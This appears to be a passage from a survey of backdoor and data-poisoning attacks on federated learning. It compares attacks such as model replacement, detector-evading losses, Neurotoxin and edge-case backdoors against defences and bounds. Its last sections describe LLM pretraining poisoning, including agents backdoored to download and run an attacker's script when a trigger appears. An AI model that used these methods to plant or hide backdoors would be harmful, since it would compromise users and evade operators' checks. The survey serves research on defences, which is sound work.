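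To build X, the attacker starts from the current global model and trains it on batches of 64 images, 20 of which show the backdoor feature and have the wrong label. The ordinary images preserve accuracy on the main task. The attacker also uses a lower learning rate than honest participants, which keeps X close to x(t). For word prediction, the attacker replaces the end of each training sequence with the trigger sentence and computes the loss only on the last word, so that little else in the model changes.

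### Making the update look normal

A change that is 100 times its natural size should be easy to spot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore let the attacker train X with a loss that has a second term:

Loss = α · L(class) + (1 − α) · L(anomaly)

L(class) is the usual classification loss, over both ordinary and backdoor examples. L(anomaly) measures the same property as the server's detector, and the attack assumes the attacker knows what that property is. For instance, if the detector checks the angle between a submitted model and the global one, L(anomaly) is one minus the cosine of that angle. Baruch and colleagues later used a loss of the same form to keep a backdoor within the spread of honest updates.

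Evading a detector that checks only the length of updates takes less effort. The attacker trains X without constraint, then multiplies its change from the global model by S / ‖X − x(t)‖, where S is the greatest length the server accepts. If S is 10 and X lies 0.2 from the global model, the factor is 50, half of what full replacement takes when n/η is 100. An attacker with several participants in the round can divide the change among them. With five out of 100, each update looked normal in length and the backdoor still reached 50% accuracy. If the server keeps S secret, the attacker can estimate it by having one participant send longer and longer updates until the server bans it, or by training a few honest models and measuring the length of their updates.

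The server may be unable to inspect individual updates. An update leaks information about the data behind it, so federated learning can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of a round's updates. Roughly, each pair of participants agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update then looks random on its own, but the random vectors cancel in the sum. In the example above, the server would learn that the ten changes add up to 3.00, but it could not tell that one participant had sent all of it or trace the backdoor to a sender afterwards. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean need the individual updates, so they do not work with this protocol as it stands.

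### Near-perfect after one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, dividing the data unevenly among 100 participants and selecting ten per round. The backdoor features were green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of striped walls. For word prediction, they trained a recurrent network with ten million parameters, treating 83,293 Reddit users as participants and selecting 100 per round.

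When the server selected one attacker in one round, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% on both tasks and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Data poisoning under the same conditions failed to introduce the backdoor. How long the backdoor lasted depended on the trigger. The backdoor triggered by striped walls lasted longer than the one triggered by green cars, probably because green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures. A backdoor that used a common phrase with an uncommon ending ("like driving Jeep") faded faster than one that used an unusual phrase with a common ending, but even this weak backdoor still worked for more than 20 rounds.

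On CIFAR-10 the backdoor weakened right after the attack and then recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model close to the global one but surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest training first moves the global model into that surrounding region and later often into another region where the backdoor works. The backdoor in the word predictor showed no such dip. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of that model's parameters, and each participant updates only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger is rare, few other participants update the embeddings the backdoor depends on.

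An attacker who controls more participants can expect to be selected more often. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of the participants gave the same high backdoor accuracy, averaged over 100 rounds, as poisoning the data of 20%. For word prediction, controlling 0.01% of the participants was enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 2.5%. (The paper's introduction gives the data poisoning figure as 400 participants, which would be 0.5%.) Since 0.01% of the Reddit users is eight people, the attacker can expect to be selected only once in 100 rounds, so the word prediction result depends heavily on the backdoor lasting.

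The image tests favoured the attacker because only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature, and the test pictures were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs. Replacement also worked with a pixel pattern, while data poisoning's success rate stayed at the 10% expected by chance. However, the attacker then needed 20,000 ordinary images, two-fifths of the whole training set, to keep the model from labelling nearly every image a bird.

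How long a backdoor lasted also depended on when it was planted. In 10,000 rounds of word-prediction training, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly because honest participants' large updates overwrote them, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. Operators often keep training a model after it has converged and gone into use, so an attacker may get many chances to plant a backdoor that lasts.

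Krum made the attack easier because it chooses one model instead of averaging, so the attacker does not need to scale up its own. Late in training, honest models scatter around the global model, and a backdoored model very close to the global model lies where they are most densely clustered. In a test with 1,000 participants in one round, an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them was very likely to have its model chosen. Using the median protects against model replacement, but it lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

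### Attacking from the first round

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied an attacker who controlled one participant and had a smaller aim, such as making the model label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. In their main experiments, ten participants with IID data trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, all taking part in every round. The attacker trained toward the wrong label and multiplied the resulting change by ten to offset the averaging. The model's confidence in the wrong label was 63% in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4. When the attacker also assumed that the others would repeat their previous combined update, and corrected for it in advance, the figures rose to 82%, 98% and 100%. Without scaling, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture in the attacker's data had no effect.

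A server that checks updates would reject this simple version, because the attacker's model was always more than ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the global model. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had the attacker alternate between one training step toward the wrong label and ten steps on ordinary data, with a penalty for straying from the honest participants' average update in the previous round. The attacker scaled up only the step toward the wrong label. The resulting updates passed both an accuracy check and a distance check in almost every round.

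Krum chose the alternating attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds with a scaling factor of only two, and the model still became accurate on ordinary pictures. The simple attack worked against the median without any scaling, with a confidence of nearly 90% in 11 of 14 rounds. The alternating version failed against the median, so the attacker had to give up stealth to succeed.

The two groups disagree about whose method is more practical. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the attack by Bhagoji and colleagues as a modification of their own, while Bhagoji and colleagues call the two concurrent and independent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that when the attacker scales up the malicious training, the model loses the backdoor as soon as the attacker misses a round, and that this method does not converge on large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that replacing the whole model is ineffective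 before the model has converged.

Each group's data support part of the other's criticism. When Bhagoji and colleagues raised the number of participants to 100, with ten selected per round, the backdoor was missing after some rounds in which only honest participants reported, but it was present at the end of training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early disappear quickly. The claim about large networks is harder to judge, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues give no measurements for it and Bhagoji and colleagues tested only small networks. The experiments also differ in ways that affect persistence. Honest participants with IID data pull the model in the same direction, which probably erases a backdoor faster than the diverse data of Reddit users would.

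### Does it help to limit the length of updates?

Because both attacks scale up a change, the server could shorten every update that exceeds some length M. This is norm clipping, and the server replaces each update Δ by

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against clipping combined with random noise. Differentially private training uses both to hide any one participant's influence on the model. With 1,000 participants in a round, the attack still worked if 5% of them were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop it also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy.

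Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) judged clipping more favourably in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used EMNIST handwritten digits from 3,383 users, each with about 100 digits in their own handwriting, and selected 30 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 chosen writers as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest users could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s, so their training directly counteracted the backdoor.

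Without a defence, the attack's success depended mainly on the attacker's share of users. Sun and colleagues compared shares of 3.3% (about 112 users, or one attacker per round) and 0.33% (about 11 users, or one attacker every ten rounds), and concluded that the attack weakens as the share falls below 1%. It also weakened when the attacker targeted more writers, since the model had to fit a more varied set of errors.

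Sun and colleagues then clipped updates to a maximum length M, against an attacker who took part in every round and knew M. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The attacker had to multiply its change by 30 to offset the averaging, so the change could be no longer than 3/30 = 0.1 before scaling, which left little room for a backdoor. A limit of 5 alone was too loose, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened the attack further. (The text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation.) Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the limit or the noise, and they acknowledge that an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better.

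### Rare inputs

In reply, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, chose backdoor inputs that honest participants almost never have. They call these edge cases: inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that have a very small (though not zero) probability of appearing in the data. Honest training then has few examples with which to correct the error. They tested five tasks:

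| Data | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer | Users (selected per round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photos of Southwest Airlines planes | Truck | 200 (10) |
| EMNIST digits | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 | 3,383 (30) |
| ImageNet photos | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class | 1,000 (10) |
| Sentiment140 tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative | 1,948 (10) |
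| Reddit | Sentences about Athens | A negative word | 80,000 (100) |

Their weakest attacker changes only its data, mixing rare examples with ordinary ones, and trains as instructed. A stronger attacker also controls the training and uses projected gradient descent, which moves its model back to a set distance from the global model whenever training carries it further. Its updates are then never long enough to be clipped. The strongest attacker also scales the resulting update, as in model replacement, but keeps it within the limit.

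In the tests of defences, one attacker took part every ten rounds. Wang and colleagues clipped updates at 2 on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST and at 1.5 on the tweets. Their limit on EMNIST was lower than the limit of 3 that had stopped the attack by Sun and colleagues with the same number of users, though the networks differed. The attackers who controlled their own training got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on the geometric median, provided they tuned the distance carefully. Krum again helped them by discarding honest updates. Clipping and the geometric median slowed the attacker who only changed its data but did not stop it. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum rejected that attacker's long updates.

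Enough noise did stop the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy, most of all the correct recognition of Southwest planes. Krum had a similar side effect. When Wang and colleagues also gave correctly labelled Southwest photos to ten honest participants, Krum never chose an update from any of them. In another test, Krum excluded both the attacker and an honest participant who had 588 photos of another airline's planes, and the model classified those planes poorly. A rule that rejects unusual updates cannot easily distinguish a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data.

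The two groups disagree largely because they made different assumptions about whether honest participants have correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs the attacker targets. Sun and colleagues gave honest users such examples from the start. When Wang and colleagues moved more of them to honest participants, the attack weakened on all five tasks, although it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half. Clipping slows the attacker down, and honest training then prevents the backdoor if it keeps correcting the error, but the attacker eventually succeeds when nobody else has the inputs. Such a backdoor affects few inputs, though Wang and colleagues point out that these may belong to a small group of people, such as an ethnic minority.

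Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem to explain why backdoors are hard to rule out. Neural networks generally have adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered by a tiny amount so that the network misclassifies them. They showed that one can alter one layer of the network instead of the input, so that the layer's output for the original input equals its old output for the altered one. If the input alterations have length at most ε and there are k backdoor inputs, a change to the layer of size at most ε√k/ρ is enough, where ρ measures how distinct the layer's inputs are for different examples. The proof keeps the layer's output the same for every ordinary example, which requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are ordinary and backdoor examples combined. Few real networks meet this requirement, so the theorem explains the experiments only loosely.

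### Does it help to split the trigger?

An attacker who controls several participants can also divide the trigger among them. *DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning* (2020) used a trigger of four small bars in the corner of a picture. Each of four participants trained on pictures that contained one bar, and the combined model responded to all four together. The paper reported that this distributed backdoor attack (DBA) was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than having one participant train on the whole pattern. Many later papers built on the idea or used DBA to test defences.

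Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that the comparison changed two things at once, since DBA also used four attackers instead of one. They reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that had compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers. They made that comparison in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the data and network. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning.

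They also repeated an experiment like DBA's own, with scaled updates on CIFAR-10. A hundred rounds after the last attack, the success rate was 8.5 points higher for four attackers with one bar of the trigger each than for a single attacker with the whole trigger, which reproduces the original finding. But it was 22.8 points higher for four attackers who each had the whole trigger, and one attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of them, so the advantage came from attacking four times.

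Splitting did help when Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the picture. It also let the attack work without all four bars. The most effective single bar typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models whose attackers had trained on the whole pattern. A defender who removes the full trigger might therefore leave working pieces behind, yet none of 15 papers that had used DBA as a test had checked for this. When Lian and colleagues checked, one repair method, Neural Cleanse, suppressed the single bars along with the full trigger. It was less effective overall against backdoors with the bars in the corners, whose success rate after the repair was 23 points higher than that of whole-trigger backdoors.

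### Backdoors that last

A backdoor fades because honest participants keep changing the parameters that hold it. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) proposed that the attacker use parameters that honest participants rarely change. A small number of coordinates account for most of the length of an honest gradient. The attacker finds the coordinates with the largest values in the previous round's combined update (the top 1%, for example) and sets its own gradient to zero there at every training step. This adds one line of code to an existing attack.

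They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker left in which the backdoor still worked more than half the time. The server clipped updates throughout, as tightly as it could without harming training. The table shows lifespans for a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, where the backdoor was an offensive sentence about a group of people. Except in the last row, ten devices took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one device in each round it attacked.

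| Test | Rounds attacked | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, shorter attack | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| The same, with weak noise | 40 | 13 | 41 |
| 100 devices per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |

Of the three trigger lengths, Neurotoxin helped most when the trigger was a single common word, whose parameters honest users constantly change. Noise weakened Neurotoxin more than it weakened the ordinary attack, because it also disturbs the parameters that honest users leave alone. A defence that applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update, the ones Neurotoxin avoids, weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it.

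Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticize this work in *BackFed*, a benchmark for such attacks, because it trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. The absolute lifespans may therefore partly reflect memorized examples. The comparison with the ordinary attack is less affected, because both attacks were tested the same way. Dao and colleagues also found that the code for another attack, A3FL, gave poisoned images pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they fixed this. In addition, they found that durability depends heavily on whether the malicious participants share one dataset, a factor most papers ignore.

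Newer papers report backdoors that last much longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after round 400 of training on uneven CIFAR-10 data, with FLAME as the defence. The paper's attack keeps adjusting the trigger during training, and its backdoor remained highly effective after they left, while Neurotoxin's gradually faded. *DOPA* (2025) reports that a backdoor from one malicious client kept a success rate near 100% for 2,000 rounds under two defences, one based on the geometric median, and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

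A backdoor that is stronger at first can fade sooner. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), attackers who poisoned continuously reached an average peak success of 77.1% under plain averaging, compared with 56.7% for those who poisoned occasionally. But in one setting, the continuous attack's success settled below 25% within 53 rounds of the attack's end, while the occasional attack's took 250 rounds.

These numbers of rounds are hard to compare, because how much of a backdoor one round of honest training erases depends on the learning rate, the data and how far the model has converged. Lian and colleagues also insist on distinguishing a backdoor's persistence from its success while attackers are still active. Of the 19 studies they reviewed, 12 had not measured what happens to the backdoor once only honest participants remain.

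Detection has moved toward combining several kinds of evidence. FedMAST, the defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), scores each update on its structure, its spectrum and the client's past behaviour, then limits or quarantines suspicious clients. Such a defence requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Zhang and colleagues say deployed systems do not use detection because of this conflict.

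Another defence is to give the server some trusted data of its own. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested this on three network intrusion detection datasets, with six runs per setting and an attacker who knew the defence. When the data were very uneven, a rule that compares how client models represent the trusted data classified better and more stably than FLTrust. It also substantially lowered the backdoor's success when the unevenness was severe or there were many attackers. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy only slightly but did not mitigate the backdoor at any privacy level they tried, whereas clipping and noise had worked for Sun and colleagues on handwritten digits.

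## Is poisoned training data enough, or must the attacker control the messages?

Most of the attacks described so far need an attacker who can send the server any vector. Critics such as Shejwalkar and colleagues call this unrealistic when most workers are trusted machines running the operator's software. Their objection would be much weaker if poisoned data, which is easier to plant, could do the same damage as forged updates. It can in some settings, but the strongest results assume either a simple model or an attacker who can change the data at every step.

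### Flipped labels

The simplest way to poison data is to change the labels. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), corrupt workers relabeled all their pictures of one class as another, for instance every dog as a cat, and then trained as instructed. This attack requires no knowledge of the model, the aggregation rule or anyone else's data. The experiments divided the training pictures of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST randomly among 50 workers. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five workers and averaged their models.

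With 40% of the workers corrupt, the CIFAR-10 model no longer recognized any dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so an operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss such an attack. With 30% corrupt, the model still recognized 19.7% of the dogs. With 10% corrupt, the share of pictures recognized in the attacked class fell by about six percentage points for each of three pairs of classes, and recognition of the eight classes outside the pair hardly changed.

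The model recovered when the corrupt workers stopped after round 75. If they instead started at round 75, the outcome depended mostly on who took part at the end. On CIFAR-10, recognition of the attacked class was 12 points lower on average when the last round included a corrupt worker. Honest workers hold thousands of correctly labelled dog images, so every round without an attacker repairs some of the error.

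Flipped labels also leave a trace in the updates that workers send. Tolpegin and colleagues measured how each worker changed the parameters that feed the model's output for the attacked class, then reduced those changes to two numbers and plotted them. The corrupt workers' updates formed a separate cluster, even when only one worker in 50 was corrupt. However, the researchers judged the separation by eye, and the corrupt workers did not try to avoid detection.

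### Turning a gradient attack into data

Flipping labels is crude because the attacker ignores the update that the false data will produce. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in some systems, more carefully chosen data can achieve whatever a forged gradient can.

Their theorem concerns personalized federated learning, in which each worker i has its own model θᵢ and the server keeps a global model ρ that helps the workers improve theirs. Training minimizes

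Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²

where Lᵢ is the loss on worker i's data and the second sum penalizes each worker's distance from the global model. (With a very large λ, all the models coincide and this becomes ordinary federated learning.) Each worker fits its own model and reports the gradient of its penalty, 2λ(ρ − θᵢ). The server adds up these gradients and takes a step. The gradients cancel when ρ is the average of the workers' models, and training stops there.

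Suppose that an attacker has a target for ρ. The theorem says that a gradient attack whose reports settle down can bring ρ to the target if and only if, for any margin ε > 0, some dataset makes training end within ε of it. The proof replaces the forged gradients with a false model, and then the false model with false data:

1. Let g be the gradient on which the attacker's reports settle. A worker whose own model stays at θ = ρ − g/(2λ) reports the same g when ρ is at the target, so the attacker can hold this model fixed instead of forging gradients.
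2. The attacker draws many inputs and labels them as the model θ would. Training on these examples produces a model very close to θ.

The second step relies on a guarantee meant to benefit honest workers. A worker who supplies enough consistent data must get the model that fits that data, to any desired accuracy, whatever the other workers supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

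For example, suppose the model predicts y = θx, and three honest workers hold so much data that their local models stay at θ = 1. An attacker who wants the averaged model to be ρ = 5 needs a local model of 17, because (1 + 1 + 1 + 17)/4 = 5. Training on many examples such as (1, 17) and (2, 34) produces that model. The attacker could even hand over the dataset and prove that it had computed every gradient correctly.

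The theorem requires convex loss functions, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack that converges, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing its reports to stop training from settling. It also establishes only that a suitable dataset exists. That dataset may be very large, and hard to find without knowing the other workers' data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the learning guarantee for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally lack it, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function, so no amount of data singles out one set of parameters. The theory still covers a network if only its last layer is being trained and the attacker can produce inputs that the earlier layers turn into the vectors the attack needs.

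Known limits on Byzantine learning also apply to data poisoning. If f of n workers poison their data, no algorithm can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between honest workers. The same limit applies to resilient averaging when attackers can send arbitrary updates.

### Two thousand images against sixty thousand

To make the attack practical, Farhadkhani and colleagues began with a gradient attack. The attacker uses the last two global models to calculate the sum of the other workers' gradients in the previous round. It assumes they will send the same gradients again and reports the gradient that would then bring ρ to the target. In the test, the target was a linear classifier that labels every MNIST digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. One attacker succeeded against ten honest workers with 6,000 images each.

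The attacker then needed data with the same effect. The attacker generated images near the boundary where the false model assigns equal probability to all ten labels, since these carry the most information about where the boundary runs. Random images labelled by the false model would also work, but it might take too many of them. Two thousand of the generated images, 3.3% of the number of honest images, were enough to make the global model learn the false labels. These images had pixel values outside the valid range. Images with valid pixel values worked equally well, but far more were needed.

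The gradient attack failed when the penalty used plain distance instead of squared distance. Plain distance limits the length of each worker's gradient to λ, however far its model is from the others. With squared distance, the global model is an average, so the experiment shows only that poisoned data can exploit the known weakness of averaging, not that it can defeat a robust rule.

### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

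Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, looked for a similar correspondence in neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex. They borrowed a method from privacy attacks, in which someone reconstructs a worker's private picture from the gradient it sent. A privacy attack always has a solution because a real picture produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may match no picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, while a gradient in the main experiments had one for each of the network's 1.6 million parameters.

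At each training step, the attacker uses its own data to estimate the mean ḡ and standard deviation σ of honest gradients. It then picks a malicious gradient, such as the ḡ − zσ of *A Little Is Enough*. Next, it computes the gradient that its pictures produce under the current model and adjusts their pixels to reduce the squared distance between that gradient and the malicious one. It resets any pixel that leaves the valid range to the nearest valid value. The attacker repeats these adjustments many times, recomputing the pictures' gradient each time, and then submits the pictures.

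The table compares this attack with directly forged gradients of the same kind. Poison percentages are shares of each batch, and each accuracy is the highest reached on validation data during training. Adam is a variant of SGD that rescales steps according to the size of recent gradients.

| Training method | Forged gradients | Poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with averaging | Reduced to guessing at 1% poison | Three of four runs diverged at 1% poison |
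| SGD with Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% | 15.0% accuracy at 5% poison | Large loss of accuracy at 5% poison |
| Adam with averaging (67.1% without attack) | Reduced to guessing at 1% poison | 66.3% accuracy at 1% poison, 62.1% at 20% |

Bouaziz and colleagues describe the collapse under SGD as the first time poisoned data had made a neural network useless. Multi-Krum accepted over 90% of the poisoned pictures at both 1% and 5% poison, so their gradients passed for honest ones. Under Adam, the pictures mainly slowed training. With 20% poison, the model took 22 epochs to reach its best accuracy, compared with four without an attack. Forged gradients ruined training under Adam at 1%, so the pictures' gradients must have matched the forged ones only partly.

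Other malicious gradients were harder to imitate with poisoned pictures. Under SGD with averaging, pictures meant to reverse the honest gradient, or to make the average gradient perpendicular to it, did little more than slow training when 1% of the training data was poisoned. The attack also weakened when the poisoned pictures had to stay close to real ones. An operator who kept the best model from before the collapse lost less.

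This attacker knows the current parameters and makes new poison at every step, whereas most data poisoners prepare a dataset once. Bouaziz and colleagues chose this setup so that the two attackers would differ only in whether the gradients sent to the server were computed honestly. But someone who can read the model on a device and swap its training images at every step already has much of the access that model poisoning requires, so the experiment does little to answer the objection about trusted software.

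### Are Byzantine defences the right tool against poisoned data?

If data poisoners are weaker than Byzantine workers, a defence built only against poisoned data might lose less accuracy. In their 2024 analysis, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that for untargeted attacks there is little to gain. With f of n workers holding entirely corrupt data, every algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can be left with an excess loss on the order of

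(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

where ζ² bounds how much the honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ, and μ measures how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves an error of the same order even when the f workers are Byzantine.

The lower bound holds even without forged messages. Suppose that 14 of 20 workers hold data whose best answer is 0, the other six hold data whose best answer is 10, and six workers are corrupt. If the six with 10 are corrupt, the right answer is 0. If six of those with 0 are corrupt, the honest workers are eight with 0 and six with 10, and the right answer is about 4.3. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 2.1 in one of them.

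The lower and upper bounds are of the same order, but the constants in the proofs leave a wide gap between them. For 20 workers, six of them bad, the lower bound is about 0.11ζ²/μ and the upper bound is about 35ζ²/μ, more than 300 times as high. The theorem also assumes that training cannot get stuck at a flat spot where the loss is still high, which neural networks do not guarantee, and it does not cover backdoors.

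Defending against poison spread across all the workers requires a second filter. Farhadkhani and colleagues have each worker apply a trimmed mean to the gradients of its individual examples before reporting. If b of the m examples on every worker may be corrupt, the poison then adds an error on the order of (b/m) · (σ²/μ), where σ² is the variance between examples on the same worker. When data differ greatly between workers, an attacker with a fixed number of bad examples can do more harm by filling a few workers with them than by spreading them out.

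These results concern the loss on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) found that the two kinds of attacker also differ in how they affect the model's performance on new data. The paper measured how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes, since models that are very sensitive to single examples tend to generalize badly. For convex losses and a near-optimal robust rule, with f bad workers out of n, poisoned data add a term of order f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. Byzantine workers add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up a third or more of the total. With nine bad workers out of 20, and ignoring constants, the two terms are 0.8 and 2.1. Byzantine workers can watch the honest updates and switch their behaviour when a single example changes, whereas a poisoned dataset is fixed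 in advance. The paper has no strong lower bound for Byzantine shares below a third, which are more realistic.

A robust rule can even do worse than a plain average against flipped labels when workers' data differ. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) cites a *Journal of Machine Learning Research* paper titled *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators*. One possible reason is that a worker with false labels still computes real gradients, whose length is often limited, so a few such workers cannot move an average far. A robust rule, however, may discard honest workers whose data are unusual.

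### A few hundred documents

All these bounds depend on the attacker's share, f/n or b/m. For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the share. The evidence comes from experiments on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Each model was trained at a single site, so the attacker could act only through the training data.

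Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

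The same held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

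Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more harmful behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

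The headline figure of about 92% for the largest model is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. Hu and colleagues justify this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The success rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. The table gives success rates in % after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

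| Parameters | File path: at least one of 32 | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least one of 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The success rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The results above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Documents that instead showed sample conversations with the malicious command reached only 3.2% for the file path in the largest model, again counting one success in 32.

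Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string and a single run of the largest model. The rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour and on the training that follows. Every model in Hu and colleagues' study was trained on the same amount of text, so the results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data mattered.

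An attacker's share of the data is thus a poor measure of the danger from a backdoor. If 1,000 workers equally divided the 260 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents would make up 0.16% of one worker's text. Under a bound based on f/n, this attacker's effect would be negligible, which is correct for the average loss but not for the backdoor. As with rare inputs in federated learning, clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it corrects little. The share matters more for an attack like relabeling dogs as cats, because many honest examples contradict it.

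## How well do the attacks work under realistic conditions?

Most of the untargeted attacks described so far used about a fifth of the workers or more. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could gather such a share of the phones in a deployed system. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to have 25% of its clients. The paper concludes that defences with little overhead are enough to protect deployed federated learning against untargeted poisoning, and it questions the need for ones with more. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

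### What can an attacker afford?

The table compares the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic with those in earlier work on untargeted attacks. They based their ranges on surveys and expert discussions, so the upper limits on attackers are informed judgements rather than measurements.

| | Judged realistic | Usual in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 1,000 to 10 billion phones, or 2 to 100 organizations | 50 to 100 |
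| Clients picked per round | A small fraction of phones, or all organizations | All |
| Share under a model poisoner's control | At most 0.01% | 20% to 50% |
| Share under a data poisoner's control | At most 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Poisoned examples per compromised client | Up to 100 times an honest client's data | About as many as an honest client has |

They find only two kinds of untargeted attacker plausible. One poisons data once, before training, and never sees the model. The other poisons the model and adapts the attack whenever the server picks a compromised device. Both may know the aggregation rule, but neither sees honest clients' data.

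The maximum share of devices an attacker could control is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each one and keep control of it. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock their software, rent a network of hijacked devices, or exploit a popular app. They must then evade antivirus software and Android's checks for tampered devices, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider might control a double-digit percentage of devices, but would probably control the server as well.

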